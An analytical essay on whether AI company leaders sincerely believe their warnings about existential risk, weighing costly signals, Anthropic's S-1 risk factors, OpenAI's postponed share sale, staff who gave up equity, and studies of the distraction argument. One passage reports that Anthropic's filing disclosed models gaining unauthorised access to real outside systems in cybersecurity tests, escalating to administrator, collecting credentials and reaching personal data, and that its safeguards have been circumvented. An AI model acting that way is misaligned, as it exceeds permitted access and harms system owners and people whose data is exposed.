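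The best-known attempt to sort such signals for AI is *Decoding Intentions*, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published in October 2023 at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They call a signal costly if the sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. They drew on research about international relations, where a government has to work out whether a rival's threat is a bluff, and described four ways a signal can become costly.

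| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | On breaking a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing to let others verify what an AI system does |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later benefits can offset them | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

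A bare p(doom) involves none of these, since it contains no promise to break and requires no spending, but a commitment made alongside it might. For instance, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. That commitment tied the company's hands at once and will cost it something every month the evaluators are there.

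A commitment is more credible when it is harder for the speaker to undo. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that can generally elect a majority of the board. This looks like a serious commitment to put safety ahead of profit, but Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the commitment binds them only as long as they agree with it.

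*Decoding Intentions* compares Anthropic with OpenAI in a case study of language models. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner read the delay as a signal of restraint for which Anthropic gave up, over time, the customers and attention that an earlier release would have brought. OpenAI had also tried to signal care, by publishing a long account of GPT-4's dangers alongside the model. They thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out that signal, because it seemed to have set off "frantic corner-cutting" among competitors.

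Their reading of the delay is open to doubt, because a young company short of computing power has other reasons to put off a launch, and the explanation that the delay was an act of restraint came from Anthropic itself. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not every signal is intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about it and told colleagues by email that it was dangerous for the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. He argued that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not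 been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the argument over the paper began, so the paper didn't cause the dismissal by itself. But Altman's complaint made sense under signalling theory. An OpenAI director has far more to lose by criticizing the company than an unconnected academic does, so readers have more reason to think that the director is sincere.

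### How far a statement should move you

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a statement's cost to the speaker matters. The percentages in this example are invented. A leader counts as sincere if he or she believes that AI might well cause an existential catastrophe, and you start by giving a particular leader a 50% chance of being sincere.

Now suppose the leader gives a grave warning on a podcast. Perhaps 80% of sincere leaders would do this, and so would 60% of insincere ones, because it makes their product sound powerful or because the interviewer asked. If there are 100 leaders of each kind, 80 sincere and 60 insincere ones give the warning. Hearing it therefore raises the chance that this leader is sincere only slightly, from 50% to 57% (80 out of 140).

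Suppose instead that the leader makes a large sacrifice that 20% of sincere leaders and only 1% of insincere ones would make. Out of the same 200 people, 20 sincere leaders and one insincere leader would make it, so the chance that the leader is sincere is 20 out of 21, or about 95%.

The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere leaders who would do it ÷ share of insincere leaders who would do it)

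The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 1.33 for the podcast and 20 for the expensive act. The table shows what to conclude from two starting points, both when a leader does these things and when a leader doesn't.

| What you observe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A podcast warning | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| No podcast warning | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
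| The expensive act | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| No expensive act | 0.81 | 45% | 8% |

On these figures, a leader who never makes a sacrifice loses little credibility, because most sincere people wouldn't have made one either. When nearly everyone who worries about AI says so, silence is mildly informative, and more informative than a warning.

The tenth podcast warning from a leader adds almost no evidence to the first, because someone who has settled on a message will repeat it on every podcast, whatever the reason for choosing it. The ratios for ten warnings would multiply to about 18, nearly as much as the expensive act, only if the warnings were independent pieces of evidence.

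The result is most sensitive to the assumption that 1% of insincere leaders would take the expensive step. If 5% would, the ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the chance of sincerity from 95% to 80%. So in a real case, the main question is why someone who didn't believe the warning might have done the same. Even a sincere warning can be wrong, as when people gave up everything they owned for prophecies that failed.

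### Interviews and open letters

A leader who gives a number in an interview risks very little by doing so. The State of AI, a website, argues that for five years Anthropic had lost unusually little by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its competitors. Investors don't seem to have penalized the company for it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. But he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about an operational failure like the faulty software update that wiped out much of CrowdStrike's market value, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Investors can do little to hedge against extinction, whereas they can sell their shares in a company whose software fails.

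An employee can have more to lose than a chief executive by making the same statement. Weeks before his employer hoped to sell shares, Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His chief executive had already said 25% in public, which made Hubinger's estimate somewhat safer to give, but it's harder to think of a selfish reason for saying the company had no plan yet.

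Open letters differ in how much they ask of their signatories. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a single sentence that committed nobody to anything, and the chief executives who signed it did so alongside their main competitors. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed that letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

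In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies to let people raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently thought that signing by name could harm them. Withholding a name lowers that risk, so a stranger can give the signature less weight.

### The "existential risks" passage in Anthropic's filing

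Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a document that includes a list of risks to investors, called risk factors. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called its risk factors the wildest in history, and most headlines quoted the same phrase, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

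ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then lists regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if people develop and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't state in that sentence that it shares the concern, and gives no probability. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, could have agreed with the sentence without contradicting himself, since he would accept that other people have raised concerns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the passage alongside Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, which is far more definite.

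American law gives a company good reason to include such a sentence. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if the filing contained a false statement or left out an important fact. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. The directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care. Courts are also more likely to dismiss a complaint about an optimistic forecast if it came with specific warnings. Including the warning therefore protects the company. If the company left it out, investors who sued could quote Amodei and Hubinger to argue that the filing omitted an important fact.

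Anthropic would have included the passage for the same reason whether or not it was sincere, so the passage is almost no evidence of sincerity (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The State of AI had expected the filing to be revealing because officers and directors would have to sign it. Having to sign does make false statements of fact riskier for them, but it also gives them a reason to prefer general, pessimistic warnings, which are safer to sign.

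The law can't be the whole explanation, because other companies face it too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its chief executive had put the risk at 20%. Yet Mills thinks Anthropic is the first company in modern times to go to such extremes, and Reuters found few if any comparable warnings. SpaceX is mostly a rocket business, which may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's staff also talk about extinction constantly, so it had more to disclose.

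Several reports treated the length of the risk section as evidence of alarm, but their counts differ because reporters used different versions. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) counted only the main body of a prospectus that its reporters saw in September, before it was public. An Associated Press count in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* covers the S-1 that Anthropic made public in October.

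| Count | Version of Anthropic's filing | Anthropic's risk pages | SpaceX's risk pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Before publication, main body only | About 80 of 261 (31%) | About 38 of 277 (14%) |
| Associated Press | Public S-1 of 26 October | 93 of 335 (28%) | 38 of more than 250 (15% at most) |

Neither agency says which version of SpaceX's filing it used. Either way, Anthropic gave about twice as large a share of its document to risks as SpaceX did. The two page counts cover different documents, so the extra 13 pages in October don't show that the company became more worried that month.

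The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how much a company fears its own technology. By Mills's count, Anthropic's section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. But the second-longest in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology not generally seen as an existential threat. Much of Anthropic's section concerns other matters, such as its dispute with the Pentagon and its enormous commitments to buy computing power. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies commonly list a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

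Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He notes that existential risk comes up only briefly, always in the passive voice, and suspects that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he's right, reporters were wrong to take the passage for an extraordinary confession, and Amodei has been franker on podcasts.

The statements of fact in the filing are better evidence than the sentence about humanity, though they do little to help anyone estimate the probability of extinction. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. The company also admitted that its safeguards are incomplete and that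 others have got around them. These admissions might well put off customers, and a false account would expose everyone who signed the filing to lawsuits.

### OpenAI's postponed share sale

Delaying a trillion-dollar share sale for safety would be a much more expensive signal. Sam Altman appeared to send one on 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when he told Fortune that, with so much going on in AI safety, this was "an ill-advised moment" to go public. Ma reports that he ruled out 2026 and said he was happy to wait to do what safety required. In the same interview, he called a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade unacceptable, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

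OpenAI, however, had been moving towards the same date for months. When it announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, it said this "may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Fortune noted around then that Altman was reluctant to run a public company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) summarises the reasons the newspaper's sources gave. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $730 billion in the last private sale, and called anything lower a "nonstarter". His advisers were worried about volatile markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares from a high of $202 to $153. OpenAI was also losing money, and ChatGPT had stalled at around 900 million users.

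In August, a month before Altman's interview, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She left open an earlier date if business kept improving, but pointed out that the company had raised $122 billion in March and so had no urgent need for the money.

There is some evidence that Altman had more than the price in mind. *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, in The Decoder, reports that he told staff in a message that progress on self-improving AI might delay the listing, because the world could change in surprising ways and it might be better to be private while it did. The Decoder's own explanation was that OpenAI was burning cash while Anthropic's growth looked stronger. Altman's argument to Fortune that a company without public shareholders would find it easier to slow down is also reasonable.

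Later remarks and events fit the commercial explanation better. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company would list when the time was right and that he felt "extremely good about the business" (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). By 1 December, OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut the target for its latest private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and lowered the valuation it was seeking, because investors had shown less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

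OpenAI would probably have postponed its listing even if it cared nothing for safety. The only thing Altman clearly gave up in September was the chance of an earlier listing, which Friar had kept open, and market conditions meant that chance wasn't worth much. The postponement would be strong evidence of concern for safety if OpenAI had turned down a good price in order to wait.

### Shares given up by departing staff

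The clearest sacrifices have come from people who left. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He could have waited for the shares to vest and then posted the same thread, as someone who wanted only attention probably would have.

He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still stood to gain if frightening talk makes AI companies look more valuable, as some critics believe. But he accused OpenAI by name and called for a slowdown that would hurt both companies, so he would lose money if the public took his advice. The shares therefore seem to me weak grounds for suspicion.

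What he gave up is evidence only of his own belief. His most quoted claim was about what other people at the companies believe, and he could be honest and still misjudge them. He also wasn't reporting wrongdoing. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would come under pressure to do so later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, took a bigger risk. OpenAI was then asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he put at around 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat, and he kept the equity.

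Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, so the signal is no weaker. It is stronger than Coxon's because he was giving up property he already had, and because he has said how much of his wealth it was, while the value of Coxon's forgone shares isn't public. Someone who didn't believe the warnings would have made the same choice only if they expected to earn a great deal as a critic.

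### What leaders have paid

Neither of these men was a lab leader, and no leader has given up anything comparable over a p(doom). The nearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to agree to the government using its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of significant damage to its reputation however the court case ends. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's objections were sincere, since a company that was only posing would probably have given in. But those objections concerned surveillance and weapons, and someone could hold them firmly while thinking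 extinction by AI absurd.

Rosenstock's problem may explain why leaders haven't done more. The obvious sacrifice would be to stop building frontier models, but a leader who accepts the race argument thinks this would let someone less careful shape the future. Such a leader could be entirely sincere and still never make a sacrifice, which is a reason not to treat the lack of one as proof of bad faith. However, the race argument is also convenient for an insincere leader to believe.

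Amodei and Altman both said in September that the industry needed to slow frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that, apart from admitting the evaluators, Anthropic won't do this unless the others do. A leader who expects the others to refuse risks little by offering to slow down if everyone else does, because the company would bear the burden of slowing down only if they accepted.

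## Testing whether a warning is belief, marketing or lobbying

No lab leader has yet sacrificed enough over a warning to prove that it is sincere. But real fear and a sales campaign should produce different evidence. You can look at who else gives the same warning, when they started giving it, and what they say to people who aren't customers.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the leaders really believe AI might destroy humanity, and build it anyway because they expect enormous benefits or think rivals will build it if they don't. Similarly, some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb were frightened of it, but more frightened that Germany would get one first.

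Others think such warnings are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction.

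Warnings can also be seen as attempts at regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects several versions of this charge. One is that legislators alarmed by executives' warnings turn to those same executives for guidance. Another is that large companies can afford the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. A third is that a company can escape rules on the systems it sells by calling loudly for rules on systems that don't exist yet.

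The AI labs have rivals they would like to shut out. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. Customers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, often much more cheaply than using a closed one.

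The last explanation is that warnings about extinction distract people from biased software, copyright and surveillance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives a stronger version, drawn from Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of surveillance by technology companies. In their view, talk of a superintelligent takeover keeps the public and regulators from noticing that a few companies are already gathering economic and computing power.

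These explanations lead you to expect different things.

| If the warnings are | Who should give them | When they should start | What leaders should say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | People with and without a stake in AI | Before the speaker had anything to sell | The same, or worse |
| Advertising | Sellers of AI, especially those looking for investors | When there is a product or a share sale to promote | That the danger is exaggerated |
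| Lobbying | Market leaders with rivals close behind | When rivals catch up or legislators start drafting rules | That the rules would hurt rivals more |
| Distraction | Companies in trouble over present harms | After the complaints about those harms | That the complaints are what worries them |

### What leaders said before they had companies

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long worried about AI himself, thinks the three cynical explanations are easy to refute. The most useful of his three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is his claim that the leaders now giving these warnings gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies.

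His main example is Dario Amodei. On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, Amodei took part in a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit researching how to make superintelligent AI safe. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no AI product to sell. The transcript runs to 62 pages, and he was presumably interested in world-ending AI if he argued about it for that long without pay.

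But Amodei was one of the sceptics for most of the discussion, and he wasn't giving the same warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and ends up filling the universe with smiley faces. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei found this whole class of failure implausible.

The full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows why. Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude goal would probably have too crude a picture of the world to be dangerous. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first break down over a mistake like this, so some of the work of making an AI function might also make it safe. He also doubted that having learned parts nobody could inspect necessarily made an AI dangerous. He agreed that a very capable AI could in principle have worthless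 goals, but he gave no probability of disaster and said that whether the subject deserved a separate field was part of what they were debating.

The 2013 discussion shows that he took the question seriously but hadn't made up his mind. Even so, it is evidence against the view that he took up the subject to sell Claude.

Alexander's evidence from 2017 is better. Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety. He feared that companies would race to build powerful AI first and let safety slide, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on how to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually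 work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

This happened inside the company, with no customers or regulators to impress, and Brockman apparently didn't see preventing a catastrophe as a way to raise money. The story depends on Hedley's memory of events about nine years earlier, but Amodei expressed the same worry on the podcast, which doesn't rely on that memory. In September 2026 he called for companies to slow down together, which is close to what he wanted in 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic.

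Sam Altman's early record is less useful. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by June he was co-founding OpenAI. One of the reasons OpenAI gave for existing was to build AI more safely than Google, so the fear was part of its pitch from the start.

But later events don't look much like a campaign to sell AI through fear. As OpenAI grew, Altman talked about extinction less. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go, partly because he had a reputation as a doomer. Both men were raising enormous sums in these years, so if fear had been a successful sales pitch, they would have had good reason to keep using it.

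The warnings resumed in September 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares. This timing fits the advertising explanation better. But the warnings followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, and neither man chose when that happened.

### Who warns and who plays it down

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the work behind modern AI and now campaign about its dangers. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

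Some of Alexander's outsiders are less independent than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Alexander lists Paul Christiano among those who left a company to raise the alarm. That was true in 2021, but Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board a month before the essay came out. Others on the list, such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, formed their views in or around the same labs.

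The survey doesn't have this problem, and together with Bengio it is enough to show that the companies didn't invent the fear, but not that their leaders share it. An advertiser would rather use a fear that respectable academics already have than make one up. Bristow and colleagues point out that academics who talk about existential risk can unintentionally promote corporate interests.

The leaders of the biggest sellers, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, mostly play down the danger of AI. The advertising explanation does not easily account for this, because if warnings sold AI, you would expect these leaders to give them constantly. Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover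 was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only sitting head of a technology giant who had said outright that AI could end humanity.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought Musk's warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

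*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say in public, found that an estimated 62% acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 100, 32% acknowledged none. The developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, which is consistent with either sincere concern or marketing. Across all the companies, the risks mentioned most often were discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Companies rarely mentioned misalignment, the risk behind most talk of extinction. This is the opposite of what we would expect if big business were using talk of rogue superintelligence to distract people from discrimination.

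Warning about danger may be good advertising only for a young lab, which has to convince investors that it is building the most important technology in history. Amazon has other sources of income and sells to cautious corporate customers. This difference could explain why Anthropic warns and Amazon doesn't, but so could sincerity, since Anthropic's founders were afraid of AI and Amazon started as an online bookstore.

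Serazio's own research gives some evidence against the idea that AI companies deliberately use fear to sell their products. He studied more than seventy recent commercials for AI and found themes like entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes promote convenience, encouraging viewers to let AI organise their book club or write their child's fan letter.

Serazio, however, argues that the warnings of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He may well be right, but a warning's effect on sales doesn't show whether the speaker believes it. Someone who screams that a dog is vicious may raise its price as a guard dog, whether or not they are really afraid of it.

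### Whether a plot would make sense

Alexander's third argument is that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as a corporate plot, because a company that persuades people its product might kill them is inviting them to ban it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), makes a similar point about distraction: a company that frightens legislators about future AI will probably end up with more regulation of present AI as well.

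This seems the weakest of the three arguments. Companies often do foolish things, and it isn't obvious that this one would be foolish in the short run. An executive who wants a high share price next month may accept a greater risk of regulation next year.

How the companies treat their own staff is more telling. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that AI companies, and Anthropic especially, discourage current staff from discussing existential risk in public, mainly through cultural pressure. He says this is why interviews on the subject tend to feature former employees, and he argues that companies wouldn't censor a message they were trying to spread.

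A company that uses extinction warnings as marketing might still discourage its researchers from discussing the risk publicly, because companies with a marketing plan usually want to control the message. Any such pressure at Anthropic can't be overwhelming, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both posted about extinction while working there.

The limited evidence from private conversations suggests that the warnings are sincere. Coxon said that executives expressed more fear in private than they did to the press. Around 2023, a staff member at one of the leading companies told a journalist that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and that the concern was usually genuine. Both sources come from the same culture, and leaders might exaggerate their concern to staff who joined because they cared about safety. Still, the marketing explanation requires executives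 to be relaxed in private about the dangers they warn of publicly, and neither source describes an executive like that.

### Lobbying and the call to slow down

Lobbying is much harder to rule out, because a leader who sincerely believed the warnings would ask for many of the same rules as a cynic who wanted to keep out competitors. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone wants a small number of careful organisations to build it under supervision, and if they run one of those organisations, they probably think theirs is among the careful ones.

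Even hostile critics often accept that AI company leaders believe their own warnings. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a fiercely partisan attack, accuses Amodei and others of wanting to be permanent gatekeepers but grants that most of them are sincere. Max von Thun, Europe director at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many views on AI safety are "very genuinely held". He still worries about the conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" to protect them from cheaper models.

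The political scientist Ian Bremmer suggested another motive in a September 2026 article for GZERO Media. He thinks AI companies gain by building excitement before their share sales, but also by encouraging everyone to slow down, because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics, describes a similar suspicion, that the companies want to stop spending money on a race none of them can win.

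This explains quite well why leaders called for a slowdown in 2026 and not in 2023. It doesn't explain why Amodei wanted labs to cooperate in 2017, before any of them was spending on this scale. A freeze on all labs would keep the leaders in front, but if only the leading labs slowed down, rivals four months behind would catch up by the spring. Amodei's proposal covers China as well as the United States, but both a sincere person and a cynical one would insist on that.

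A better test would be whether a company leader supports a rule that binds the leading labs but exempts their smaller rivals. Someone who believed the warnings ought to support a sensible version of it, even though it would be no use for hurting competitors. California came close to such a rule in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

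Their opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs want to be regulated. It also casts some doubt on OpenAI's sincerity, although a person can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is bad.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who call the warnings a distraction are claiming both that companies intend them to distract and that they succeed. Researchers have mostly tested whether they succeed. If the warnings don't distract people, it is less likely that companies intend them to, since a company would have little reason to keep using a tactic that fails.

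Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

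They then ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, and it also explains why worry grew. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives were, but the tobacco and energy industries usually got their way by minimising risks. Policymakers have also acted on present harms. The governor who vetoed Senate Bill 1047 signed several bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

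The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that more attention to one worry means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues think this is often false, because concern about one risk of AI can lead people to think about the others. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may be worthwhile for reducing present harms but nearly useless against the risks of superintelligence. Overall, they find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

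One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group isn't neutral. Their evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, when legislators heard far less about extinction than they did by the end of 2026.

The best direct evidence comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines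 in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

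| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, you would expect three or four to pass an unadjusted test at that threshold.

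In six of the seven comparisons, people who read about extinction rated immediate harms slightly higher, though only one of these increases is statistically significant. In the other, from the second study, ratings fell by 0.42, which just misses significance. That fall is consistent with extinction warnings distracting people from immediate harms, and it would have been worrying if it had recurred in the larger third study, but it didn't. Participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

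This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But a participant can rate both worries highly, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection, noting that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The experiment also provides little evidence about Whittaker and Zuboff's version. Participants worried most about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and a person can be very worried about all of those without considering who owns the data centres.

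The timing also counts against the claim that these warnings are meant to distract from complaints about products. Amodei was discussing dangerous AI in 2013, when he had no products.

### Where belief and interest go together

The selection effect in who founds AI companies would produce some overlap between the people who warn about AI and the people who sell it, even if nobody were cynical. Many people still find it suspicious that the two groups overlap so much.

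Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 computer scientists expect superintelligence within their lifetimes, and that half of those 200 are afraid of it. The other 800 think the idea is silly, so they neither fear it nor try to build it. Now suppose that ten of the 200 start AI companies, and that fear doesn't affect who does. About 50% of the founders will be afraid, compared with 10% of all the computer scientists, even though none of the founders gained anything by being afraid.

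For the same reason, their sincerity may not be good evidence that they are right. These founders expected AI to be powerful before they had built any. If they were wrong, the same mistake led them both to start their companies and to fear AI.

A person's interests can also influence what they sincerely believe. Bremmer thinks AI leaders exaggerate, "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically", even though the underlying risks are real. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. She suspects that predicting doom is partly a marketing strategy for some AI leaders, but on her view a person could also make a convenient forecast without any strategy.

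One way to test a warning is to ask which beliefs would be convenient for the person giving it. For the head of an AI company, predicting that AI will be a moderately useful product in a crowded market is less convenient than predicting extinction, because it would ruin the company's share price. Amodei's split between 25% bad and 75% very good excluded that middling outcome. It is also convenient for leaders to believe that a careful company can manage the danger and that their competitors are less careful. If self-interest has distorted leaders' views, it is more likely to have affected these beliefs than the basic claim that AI is dangerous.

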